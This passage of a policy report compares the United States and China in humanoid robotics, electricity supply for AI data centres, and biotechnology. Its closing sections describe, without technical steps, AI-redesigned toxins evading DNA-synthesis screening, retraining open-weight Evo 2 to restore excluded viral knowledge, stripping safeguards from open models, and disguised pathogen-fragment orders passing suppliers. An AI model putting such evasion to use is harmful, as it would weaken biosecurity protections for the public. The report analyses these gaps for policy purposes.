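| Innovation | United States, narrowly | Best control models and simulation; China is catching up in precision parts and recently filed five times as many humanoid patents |
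| Industrial capacity | China | Scale, component suppliers and raw materials; American makers import many parts |
| Market | China | More than half of world installations; American venture capital is larger but prefers software |
| Talent | China | About 100 new university robotics programmes and returning researchers; the United States still attracts the very best |
| National leverage | China | Coordinated state support; the United States has no national robotics strategy |

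SCSP's analysts choose metrics for each category and rate each metric's importance as high, medium or low. They score both countries from 1 to 5 on every metric, then take an average weighted by importance. SCSP gives no overall score because that would require deciding how much each category matters. The "decisive lead" is therefore the analysts' interpretation of the five category results. SCSP acknowledges that the method depends on expert judgement and that Chinese data may be missing or wrong.

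SCSP also has an interest in the result. Fortune (2025) reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, co-founded SCSP, chairs it and is its main funder. In a disclosure to Congress, Schmidt (2023) listed "numerous investments" and positions at companies including Rebellion Defense, which makes military software. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, accuses him of warning Washington about Chinese AI while seeking business connections with the same industry. SCSP also wants the White House to set up a technology competitiveness council. It offers the scorecard as a sample of the council's work, and a finding that America is behind helps the case for creating one.

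SCSP's interest does not make its assessment wrong. The IFR's figures support the scores for industrial capacity and the market reasonably well. The evidence for the other two Chinese leads is weaker. SCSP marks the United States down for lacking a national strategy, which SCSP recommends, so that score partly restates its policy position. Under talent, it cites a forecast of 2.4 million unfilled American manufacturing jobs, but a shortage of factory workers is weak evidence about the supply of robot engineers. The shortage also gives factories a reason to buy robots.

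### Do more robots lead to better AI?

SCSP counts a "self-reinforcing data advantage" among China's strengths, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues explain how it is supposed to work. The newest robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Chatbot developers could train on text from the internet, but no comparable collection of recorded movements exists, so robotics developers have to gather data from robots and other machines with sensors.

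The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States, because suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries are nearby. Cheaper parts lower the price of robots, so more customers buy them. With more robots in use, companies collect more data to improve their models, which makes the robots worth buying for more jobs. A state-backed centre also encourages Chinese companies to pool their data.

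There is good evidence that cheap parts lead to more robots, but much less evidence that more robots lead to better models. Most of China's two million factory robots repeat a programmed motion all day, and a million recordings of the same weld would teach a model little about picking up an unfamiliar object. A humanoid that dances for a crowd may help its maker improve the robot's balance, but not how it uses its hands. Robots that companies run specifically to produce data are more useful, but an American company with enough money could run a few thousand of them without selling any.

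American developers also lead in control models, according to SCSP, although American companies ship very few humanoids. China's larger number of robots has not yet put it ahead. That may be because humanoid sales only took off in 2025 and the data will take time to have an effect. The next two years should test this. Cheung's *The Deployment Gap* describes a national programme that two Chinese government bodies began in June 2026 to move humanoids out of demonstration halls and into factories, warehouses, hospitals and shops. If the programme works, China will have much more useful data.

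Chinese robot makers also depend on Nvidia, an American company. Many of their humanoids, including the research version of Unitree's G1, use Nvidia's Jetson computers, and many developers use its software to train robots in simulation. The Jetson Orin in the G1 falls well below the performance limits in US export controls on chips, so the controls affect the training of large robot models more than the robots themselves. Washington could lower the limits, but Chinese makers would then have a strong reason to switch to Chinese chips.

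Overcapacity is another problem. In November 2025 China's economic planning agency warned of a bubble, with more than 150 companies making humanoids, many of them similar. State support also makes demand hard to gauge. China Mobile, a state-affiliated telecoms company and an investor in Unitree, bought $17 million worth of humanoids in 2025 from Unitree, AgiBot and others. But some leading companies have real businesses. Unitree made a profit of 387 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

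A glut of robots might eventually help China by bankrupting weak companies and making robots cheaper for everyone else. It would help AI less, because a robot that a company buys to please a local government and then leaves in a showroom collects no useful data.

### What changes when AI controls a machine

A robot can injure a person directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if someone follows it. Factories have traditionally managed this risk by putting robots behind fences and programming every movement in advance. The Robot Report notes that a robot that chooses its own movements is much harder to test because nobody can list everything it might do. Cutting the power stops an ordinary robot arm, but it may make a two-legged humanoid fall on someone nearby. It is also unclear who should pay for an injury when one company built the robot, another trained the model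 and a third gave the instruction.

Remote access lets companies update robots and people pilot them, but it also gives attackers a way in. In September 2025, security researchers published a flaw in several Unitree models that let someone within Bluetooth range take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The security firm Alias Robotics found that Unitree's G1 regularly sent data about itself to servers in China without notifying its owner. A robot's cameras and microphones can also record a home or a factory's production methods, and customers are often most reluctant to share the recordings that are most useful for training.

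Sobolik argues in *Embodied AI* that Beijing could use robots to steal technology, sabotage infrastructure and spy on or attack Americans. As evidence of China's intentions, he cites TikTok, fentanyl and threats to American agriculture, none of which involves robots. The technical danger is real regardless of that evidence, but it isn't limited to Chinese robots, because Chinese hackers could also break into a badly secured American one. Security rules for all connected robots would therefore cover more of the problem than a ban on Chinese brands.

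Military use is harder to prevent by regulating manufacturers. In 2022 six robot companies, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots, but the pledge does not bind their customers. In a 2024 exercise with Cambodia, the Chinese army displayed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back.

### Standards and restrictions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, and revised it in 2025. Because that standard suits fixed arms better than walking machines, ISO began work on another for robots that must keep their balance. American companies take part in this work through their trade association, A3, which publishes the American version of ISO 10218. Compliance is generally voluntary in the United States, though customers and insurers may require it.

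China's government is more directly involved. In late 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set up a standards committee for humanoids and embodied AI, with the founders of Unitree and AgiBot among its vice-chairs. Its 2026 framework covers parts, computing, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Beijing and Shanghai also have local projects, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues expect China to promote its standards at ISO. Common interfaces would make parts cheaper and data easier to pool, so the framework is industrial policy as much as safety policy. Some in China want stricter rules. On 3 December 2026, a Yicai editorial called for strict controls over a humanoid's whole life cycle.

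Proposals in Washington would restrict Chinese robots and support American ones. In September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, which can lead to tariffs. In 2026, senators from both parties proposed the American Security Robotics Act, which would stop federal agencies from buying or operating Chinese ground robots, including humanoids. The IFR reports that A3 wants a federal robotics office, tax incentives, updated safety standards and a requirement that the government buy American robots, most of which would benefit A3's members.

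A ban on federal purchases would cost little, since agencies can manage without Chinese humanoids for now. Broad tariffs would cost more. American factories buy many of their robots from Japan and Europe, and American robot makers rely on imported parts, including motors that need rare earth magnets. Tariffs on these imports would make automation more expensive in the United States, where factories already install only about one robot for every nine installed in China.

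## Does China's electricity supply give it an advantage in AI?

China generates about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States and adds far more each year, so its AI companies are unlikely to run short of power. However, a shortage of chips limits how much this helps them. American companies can buy the chips but may wait years for the power to run them.

### How much electricity each country generates

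A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which a power plant produces electricity or a data centre uses it. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of electricity, and a 1 GW plant produces one in 1,000 hours at full power. The Chinese figures below come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The American figures for generation come from the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) of the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), and those for new capacity come from the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

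| 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 10,575 TWh | 4,425 TWh |
| Increase over 2024 | about 480 TWh | 116 TWh |
| Capacity added | about 540 GW | 53 GW, including 15 GW of batteries |
| Nuclear generation | 485 TWh | roughly 800 TWh |

Capacity is a poor guide to how much power China has to spare. China added ten times as much generating capacity as the United States, but its electricity generation grew by only about four times as much. Most of the new capacity is solar and wind, and over the year China's solar panels produced only about an eighth of what they would have at constant full power. Chinese power plants of all kinds ran for an average of 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026).

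China's electricity growth is also slowing. The International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecast that Chinese demand would rise by 5.5 per cent in 2026, but it rose by 3.7 per cent in the first ten months. Beijing plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030, an average of 300 GW a year, which is well below the pace of 2025.

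American developers planned to add a record 86 GW of generating capacity in 2026, but they will probably fall short. In February they planned 43 GW of large solar plants, and by November the EIA expected solar capacity to grow by only 31 GW.

American reactors still generate more electricity than Chinese ones, but China is building far more reactors. It has been approving about ten a year and has about 30 under construction. The last two large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, and American plans for 2026 include almost no new nuclear capacity. Technology companies are instead paying to restart closed plants, including one at Three Mile Island for Microsoft.

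China and the United States spend similar sums on their grids. State Grid, which runs most of China's network, budgeted more than 650 billion yuan (about $90 billion) for 2025, while major American utilities invested roughly $80 billion in transmission and distribution in 2023. China gets more new long-distance lines for its money. Lines from its sunny, windy west to its eastern cities can now carry 340 GW, according to *China records historic green power shift*. Even so, preliminary figures show that its grid operators curtailed more than 5 per cent of wind and solar output in 2025 because they could not use or transmit it.

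### What a 1-gigawatt data centre uses

One of Nvidia's current systems links 72 AI chips and draws about 145 kilowatts, or 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting processors and networking. At that rate a 1 GW data centre could run 500,000 chips, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. If it ran at full power all year, it would use 8.76 TWh.

China's increase in electricity generation in 2025 would have supplied about 55 data centres of 1 GW each, and the American increase would have supplied 13. The world's data centres used about 485 TWh that year, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), so China's added generation was about equal to their total consumption. The IEA expects data centres to use 1,000 TWh by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By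 2030* (2026). The increase from 2025 would equal the consumption of nearly 60 data centres of 1 GW each.

Neither country can give all its new electricity to AI. Industry uses 63 per cent of China's power. "Internet data services", the closest category in Chinese statistics, used 89 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). That was 41 per cent more than a year earlier, but only 1 per cent of national demand and about 8 per cent of its growth. Charging electric vehicles accounted for twice as much of the growth. The category probably misses some data centres that companies run for themselves, but even double the reported amount would be only about 2 per cent of national demand.

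Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts a similar share for the rest of the decade. American utilities had seen little growth in demand for 15 years before the AI boom, so they are out of practice at building new capacity.

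### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

China's electricity supply gives it some advantage in AI. If a chip does half as much work per unit of electricity as a rival's, its owner can get the same work done by running more chips and paying for twice the power.

SemiAnalysis made this comparison in 2025 with Huawei's CloudMatrix, which links 384 Ascend chips. CloudMatrix did about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip system but used nearly four times the electricity. A Chinese company would therefore need about 2.3 GW to match the 1 GW data centre. The extra 11 TWh a year is only 2 or 3 per cent of what China added in 2025, so the country could easily provide it.

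The extra power would also be affordable. At an assumed price of 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost less than $700 million a year. Half a million Nvidia chips at, say, $30,000 each would cost $15 billion, or $3 billion a year if they lasted five years. While chips are this expensive, electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI. This weakens the argument in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity* (Xie, 2026) that models are becoming interchangeable and that the contest now depends on prices, which depend on electricity. The argument would be stronger if chips became cheap.

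The difficulty is making enough chips. Each Ascend in that comparison did less than a third as much work as an Nvidia chip, so matching the 1 GW data centre would take about 1.6 million of them. That is more than Huawei would make in all of 2027 under Rhodium's pessimistic estimate. Under its optimistic estimate, China could build three or four such centres if it could also get enough memory. Newer Ascend chips should do better, but Nvidia's are also improving.

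Using more chips also causes engineering problems. Chips training a large model must constantly exchange results, so each added chip creates more connections that can slow the work or fail. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among separate groups of chips, so abundant electricity probably helps China more with this work. A new cluster in Zhengzhou has 100,000 Chinese-made AI cards and could meet 5 to 10 per cent of Chinese demand if it only answered queries, according to *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), a state-media report from the site.

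China can use its advantage in electricity only as fast as it obtains chips. Elon Musk expects China to eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity supply. That could happen if Chinese chip factories catch up, but for now the United States has far more AI computing capacity despite its crowded grid.

### Why American data centres have to wait

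Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China and blames a "regulatory chokehold" for slow American construction. OpenAI would benefit substantially from looser rules, but the delays are real. Yew and Wen cite IEA estimates that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years.

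These figures support the view that America's problem is connecting data centres to the grid rather than generating enough electricity. A developer can put up a building in a year or two, but must then wait behind other customers for a substation, transformers and perhaps a new line. More power plants on the other side of the country would not shorten that wait.

But some regions are also short of generation to meet peak demand, even when the national total looks sufficient. PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, including the world's largest cluster of data centres in Northern Virginia. Its auction to secure power plants for 2028–29 fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for reliability, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026). That shortfall is nearly as much power as seven 1 GW data centres would use.

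Some developers are avoiding the queue by burning gas on site. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70 per cent in 2025, and on-site gas plants could supply them with 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Many of these projects may never get built. Satellite tracking described in IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* found many still at an early stage. AI data centres also change their power use suddenly, which gas plants handle badly, so developers are adding batteries. With the right incentives, data centres could use batteries to draw less from the grid when others need power most, which could make them easier to connect.

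### Permits, federal land and local opposition

The fear of losing to China has helped make data centres a federal priority under both parties. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres. In July, on the day it published its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration replaced that order with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The new order covers, among other projects, data centres that need more than 100 megawatts and the power lines and plants that serve them. It directs agencies to exempt more of this construction from detailed environmental review and to offer federal land. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites for data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

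For AI governance, the most important change may be in what the government requires in return for the use of federal sites. Biden's order required developers on those sites to secure their laboratories and evaluate their models' national security risks. Trump's order revoked those requirements. Companies that urgently need land and power have a strong reason to accept safety conditions, so offering federal sites gave the government useful leverage, though only over the few developers that would have built there.

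The federal government also cannot remove most of the obstacles by itself. Counties and cities control land use, and state regulators approve many power lines. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its use of water and electricity. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without air permits for months, arguing that temporary equipment was exempt. Residents and civil rights groups objected to the pollution, and the county eventually issued permits for 15 turbines. Such opposition can delay AI development, but opponents mostly want cleaner air and lower bills, so it does not replace rules about what the models can do.

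Chinese officials face less public opposition than American officials do, and they can plan data centres and power supply together. A national programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" directs data centres towards western provinces with plenty of wind and sun. In May 2026, a project at Zhongwei, in the north-west, began supplying data centres directly from 500 megawatts of solar panels, with 1,500 megawatts of wind power to follow.

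### Where American builders depend on China

Solar panels and batteries made up 79 per cent of the capacity that American developers planned to add in 2026, and China dominates both industries. It has more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity for each main stage of solar panel manufacturing. Its factories produced 833 GW of solar cells in 2025, more than five times the capacity of all the large solar plants in the United States. It also makes about three quarters of the world's battery cells. The six largest makers of wind turbines are all Chinese, according to Brookings.

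American tariffs keep out most solar panels shipped directly from China, so developers have bought many from south-east Asia, often from factories that are Chinese-owned or use Chinese materials. Chinese batteries are harder to replace, because Chinese companies lead in the cheap lithium iron phosphate cells that most new grid batteries use. Walton (2026) reports in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met* that the United States could install more than 26 GW of grid batteries in 2027. But a 2025 tax law denies credits to new solar and battery projects that use too much Chinese equipment. The US government is asking developers to build faster while making the cheapest equipment more expensive. This may be worth it for security, but it will slow some projects.

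China has less leverage over the United States in transformers, which raise or lower voltage, than in batteries, because South Korea and Mexico are also major suppliers. American factories do not make enough transformers, and Wen Yonggang, an engineer quoted by Yew and Wen, describes the United States as heavily dependent on imports from China and elsewhere. Because transformers are scarce worldwide, losing any supplier would lengthen the wait for them.

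The United States also exports energy to China. China has committed to buying 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to the EIA, though it mined 4.85 billion tonnes of its own in 2025.

Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* suggests that the two countries work together on AI that needs less electricity, since scientists in both publish openly and neither government could keep a breakthrough secret for long. Greater efficiency might not reduce total demand, because cheaper AI would attract more use. The essay also proposes norms against cyberattacks on power grids. American officials say Chinese hackers have already planted tools that could shut down critical infrastructure, which Beijing denies. Both countries' grids are gaining digital controls that attackers could exploit, so each side has something to gain from restraint. American pressure in the mid-2010s reduced Chinese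 theft of commercial secrets for a time, but Brookings thinks neither side has yet taken the idea of restraint on grid attacks seriously.

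## What is at stake in genomics and biotechnology?

Chinese companies now run nearly as many trials of innovative drugs as American companies do, and they are selling their discoveries to Western drug makers. American companies still sell far more medicines and sequencing machines. Both governments treat genetic data as a strategic resource and restrict each other's access to it. But an engineered or escaped pathogen would harm both countries wherever it came from.

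### Reading and writing DNA

A sequencer reads DNA. The most common kind copies millions of short fragments, adds dyed building blocks to them one at a time and photographs the colour of each addition. Software then pieces the fragments together into a genome, which in humans is about three billion letters long. DNA synthesis is the reverse process, in which a machine builds a strand from a sequence typed into a computer. Laboratories can order these strands by post.

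DNA sequencing and synthesis have both become cheap. Sequencing a human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s and now costs less than $1,000, according to *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the main report of NSCEB, a commission that Congress created to study biotechnology and national security. A DNA synthesiser costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Researchers can learn little from a single genome, so they build databases that link many people's genomes to their health records. These databases are more useful when they include people of varied ancestry. In the mid-2000s, researchers in Texas found that some Black Americans carried broken copies of the PCSK9 gene and had unusually low cholesterol and few heart attacks. Drug companies then developed medicines that block the protein the gene makes. Those broken copies are very rare in Europeans, so a database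 of Europeans alone might have missed them.

AI models of biology are also trained on such databases. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of structures that scientists had mostly worked out one at a time over decades. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California and Nvidia, was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from organisms of all kinds. Much of the most useful data is therefore public and is not about individual people. A huge private collection of human genomes is less useful than its size suggests if nobody has recorded the people's health or tested what the genes do.

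### Who is ahead

Illumina, based in San Diego, dominates the market for DNA sequencers. Its main Chinese rival, MGI, grew out of BGI, a genomics company in Shenzhen that also runs sequencing services and prenatal tests. MGI's machines build on technology from Complete Genomics, a Californian sequencing company that BGI bought more than a decade ago. MGI now outsells Illumina in China and advertises a price below $100 per genome on its largest machine. In March 2025 Beijing responded to American tariffs by banning Illumina from shipping sequencers to China. It lifted the ban that November during the trade truce.

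How the US and China rank in drugs depends on the stage of development. The trial figures below come from ITIF (2026), and the market shares from Groenewegen Lau's (2025) testimony to a congressional commission on China.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials of the most innovative drugs, 2016 | about 5% | 45% |
| The same, 2025 | 30% | 33% |
| Share of the world biotech market, 2024 | 4.8% | 35% |
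| Revenue of the leading sequencer maker, 2024 | about $0.45 billion (MGI) | about $4.4 billion (Illumina) |

Xinhua's *China to the fore in global pharma's hunt for new drugs* (2026) gives a more flattering figure, reporting that Chinese companies developed 827, or 47.4 per cent, of the drug candidates worldwide that entered trials for the first time in 2025. However, most candidates fail, and many resemble existing drugs. Beijing's five-year plan has a more modest target of inventing 25 per cent of the world's new drugs, according to Gardner's *China could 'corner' biopharma sector with new plan, US panel warns* (2026).

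Chinese companies usually sell a foreign company the right to develop and market a drug outside China. These licensing deals were worth about $130 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Most of that money may never be paid, because it depends on the drugs reaching milestones. Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026) reported that in September, when the year's total had passed $120 billion, the Chinese drug regulator put upfront payments at just over $10 billion. Bayer, for example, will pay Hansoh Pharma $150 million for a cancer drug and up to $3.1 billion more if the drug succeeds.

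Even so, a large company that spends $10 billion on molecules must see value in them. AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Bristol Myers Squibb have each committed more than $16 billion to work with Chinese drug makers since the start of 2025, according to the deal tracker *Drugs from China are reshaping biotech. Track the licensing deals here* (Fidler, 2025). Experts quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese Innovative Drugs' Int'l Growth, Marketing Still Need Progress* (2026) consider Chinese companies weak at running global trials and selling drugs abroad, so these companies need partners such as Bayer.

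Nobody has a good measure of who leads in biological AI. Western laboratories made the most influential models, including AlphaFold and Evo 2. BioMap, a company founded by the head of Baidu, says it built the first life-science model with more than 100 billion parameters, but a model's size is a poor guide to whether it helps find drugs. In 2023, Insilico Medicine, which has laboratories in Hong Kong, announced what it called the first fully AI-generated drug, a treatment for a deadly lung disease.

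### The biotechnology commission and its critics

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) concluded in April 2025 that China was "quickly ascending to biotechnology dominance" and that the United States had three years to respond or might never recover. The commission asked for at least $15 billion in federal money over five years, a White House coordinating office, a shared national database of biological data, and limits on American investment in Chinese biotech.

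Its 11 members include four members of Congress from both parties and Eric Schmidt, who also chairs the think tank that produced the robotics scorecard. Between April 2023 and February 2025 they and their staff consulted more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries and reviewed classified material, and the members approved the report unanimously. They report that Chinese researchers' share of the most-cited papers in synthetic biology rose from 13 per cent in 2010 to 60 per cent in 2023, while the American share fell from 45 to 7 per cent. They also cite a 2024 trade-group survey in which 79 per cent of American biopharmaceutical companies said they depended on Chinese contractors for some manufacturing.

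The claim that the loss would be permanent has much less support. Chinese companies' share of innovative trials rose from about 5 to 30 per cent in nine years, which is evidence against it. The report is also inconsistent about America's current position. It warns that the country is falling behind in key areas, but a later chapter says it "enjoys the global lead in biotechnology".

ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit* criticises the commission for lumping together cancer drugs, seeds, bioplastics and military research, which have different markets and regulators. It also argues that the commission overlooks Chinese weaknesses, such as poorly coordinated funding and a shortage of experienced managers. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that the commission finished its work before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research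 funding and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These actions may have harmed American biotech more than anything China did that spring.

The sharpest disagreement is over medicines. The commission says that America imports up to 90 per cent of its most common medicines, such as ibuprofen, from China. ChinaTalk replies that China supplied less than 6 per cent of America's imported finished medicines in 2024, and 8 per cent of the active ingredients in its prescription drugs. Both can be roughly right, because China can supply a small share of medicines overall but most of the supply of a few. *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (Bollyky, 2026) reports that 92 per cent of the key ingredients for the antibiotic amoxicillin come from China. But these are cheap, old drugs, so stockpiles and second suppliers would protect patients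 better than winning a race in gene editing.

In November 2026 the commission published an analysis of 57 licensing deals. *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported its finding that Western companies were buying Chinese drugs earlier, often before any human trial, and so passing on know-how as well as money. The commission fears that Beijing could one day withhold a breakthrough treatment during a crisis over Taiwan. Dependence on Chinese factories is a more serious problem than licensing. Licensing seems an odd target for this fear, because Beijing would find it harder to withhold a drug that a Western company has the rights and knowledge to make outside China.

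### The rules each side has built

China restricted its genetic data first. It has regulated the export of human genetic material since 1998, and it tightened the system with a State Council regulation in 2019 and detailed rules in 2023. A foreign company may not collect or store Chinese samples in China by itself. It must:

1. find a Chinese partner, which takes part in the research and shares any patents;
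2. obtain government approval, or simply file a notice for some trials aimed at selling a drug in China;
3. pass a security review before sending abroad certain sensitive data, including the sequences of more than 500 people.

China applies these rules to its own companies too. In 2015 the science ministry punished a BGI company for sending genetic data abroad online without permission, as part of research with Oxford University.

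The main American counterpart is a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. It bars Americans from giving China, Russia and four other countries, or companies and people tied to them, access to human genomic data on more than 100 Americans. For other molecular data, such as records of proteins, the limit is 1,000 people. The rule sensibly covers anonymised data, because a genome can identify a person and their relatives. It exempts federally funded research and much of the data that regulators need to approve drugs. But in the same month, the National Institutes of Health closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in the same countries.

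The BIOSECURE Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, is aimed at suppliers. It stops federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment or services from "companies of concern", and stops recipients of federal contracts and grants from using them in that work. The bill that failed in 2024 named BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics. Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) notes that the final law names nobody and leaves the government to designate companies. Fox Rothschild's *New BIOSECURE Act Targets Foreign-Linked Biotech* sets out the timetable:

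1. By 18 December 2026, the White House budget office must publish its list of companies.
2. Within another 180 days, it must issue guidance.
3. Within a year of the guidance, officials must rewrite the federal purchasing rules.
4. The ban begins 60 to 90 days later, which could be as late as autumn 2028. Many existing contracts get five more years.

Companies can be added to the list if they are on the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies, which already included BGI and MGI by January 2025. The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, which develops and makes drugs for many American companies, to the register on 8 June 2026. WuXi AppTec is suing to be removed, but if the suit fails, the company will very likely be added to the list too, according to Inside Government Contracts' *What the Updated 1260H List Means for Biotechnology Procurement* (2026).

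The two governments are now moving to restrict investment and technology exports. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed banning certain American investments in Chinese biotech, including shareholdings and some joint ventures, though the ban would probably not cover ordinary licensing. That month China proposed limits on exporting some biotechnology, including cell and gene therapy platforms.

### What the rules cost

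The best argument for the data rules is that they help protect privacy and prevent abuse, especially since people can't change their genome after it is stolen, as they could a password. The NSCEB says Chinese authorities collected genetic data from millions of people in Xinjiang and used it to identify Uyghurs. The commission also considers BGI "functionally indistinguishable" from the Chinese state, though BGI denies giving Americans' data to the Chinese government.

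Researchers bear some of the burden of these restrictions. A scientist in Shanghai who studies a rare childhood disease can no longer use American patients' records at the National Institutes of Health, and an American who wants Chinese records faces months of paperwork. Research on rare diseases is hurt most because no single country has many cases. Restrictions on MGI would also leave American laboratories with fewer alternatives to Illumina, and probably higher prices.

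Patients could lose treatments. Americans with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, already receive Carvykti, a cell therapy that Legend Biotech first developed in Nanjing. Owens and Bettelheim (2026) report in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* that the Treasury acknowledges its investment curbs could harm national security if they create serious public health risks. The head of the industry's trade association said, "We cannot restrict our way to success." His members profit from Chinese deals, but he has a point, since blocking a Chinese drug does not create an American one. But John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, complains in the committee's *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026) that American money is building up Chinese biotech while American laboratories stand empty.

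BIOSECURE will probably affect patients less than its reputation suggests. It does not cover payments by Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIOSECURE Act enacted to restrict U.S. transactions with "companies of concern"*. A drug company can therefore keep using a listed contractor for medicines these programmes pay for, as long as it keeps that contractor out of its federal contracts and grants. Some companies will still find it simpler to switch contractors.

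### Why a pathogen is different from market share

If a Chinese company sells a cancer drug that an American company would have sold, one side gains roughly what the other loses, and patients may be better off. A pandemic would harm both countries. In 1977 a flu strain almost identical to one from the early 1950s appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. Most virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because a virus circulating in people for 25 years would have changed much more.

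Sharing data also helps everyone in an outbreak. In January 2020 a team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the genome of the new coronavirus, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days without a sample of the virus. The Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. The NSCEB cites China's secrecy over Covid-19 as a reason for distrust but recommends working with China on biosafety "where prudent".

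**DNA synthesis screening** is the most practical safeguard the two countries share. A supplier compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Companies that account for most of the market, including BGI, belong to a voluntary consortium whose members do this. But screening costs money, and a customer with bad intentions can go to a supplier that skips it. Even suppliers that screen can miss dangerous orders. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 flu virus, and 36 filled them.

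The United States came close to making screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, soon after a Biden-era framework was due to take effect, Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline, although the AI Action Plan released that July supported the same requirement.

**The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines** of 2021 came from Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and a global network of science academies. They list ten principles for scientists' codes of conduct, covering matters such as research oversight, training and the publication of risky findings. It's encouraging that Chinese and American experts agreed on them during a pandemic that had badly damaged relations. But no one inspects laboratories for compliance, and the guidelines set no penalties for scientists who ignore them.

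**The Biological Weapons Convention** is binding but has no inspectors. It has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, and the United States and China both belong to it. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, then ran a secret programme that was making more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year by 1987, according to the NSCEB. Negotiators worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected it, saying it would miss cheats and expose company secrets. Biology is hard to inspect because the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he didn't explain how it would work.

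### Safeguards on AI models with biological skills

AI makes these gaps more serious. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 worked. Microsoft researchers reported the same year that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. A software update then caught 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work, but an attacker could still try the rest.

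Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. Because the model's weights are public, other researchers were later able to restore some of the missing ability by retraining it on such viruses. General chatbots can also guide a novice through laboratory work. American companies now block many requests for such help, but an open-weight model from either country can provide it to anyone who removes the model's safeguards.

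Rules based on computing power would miss many specialised models. Training Evo 2 took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A treaty that counted chips in large data centres would also miss such models. In this respect, biological AI resembles the laboratories that caused inspection plans to fail in 2001.

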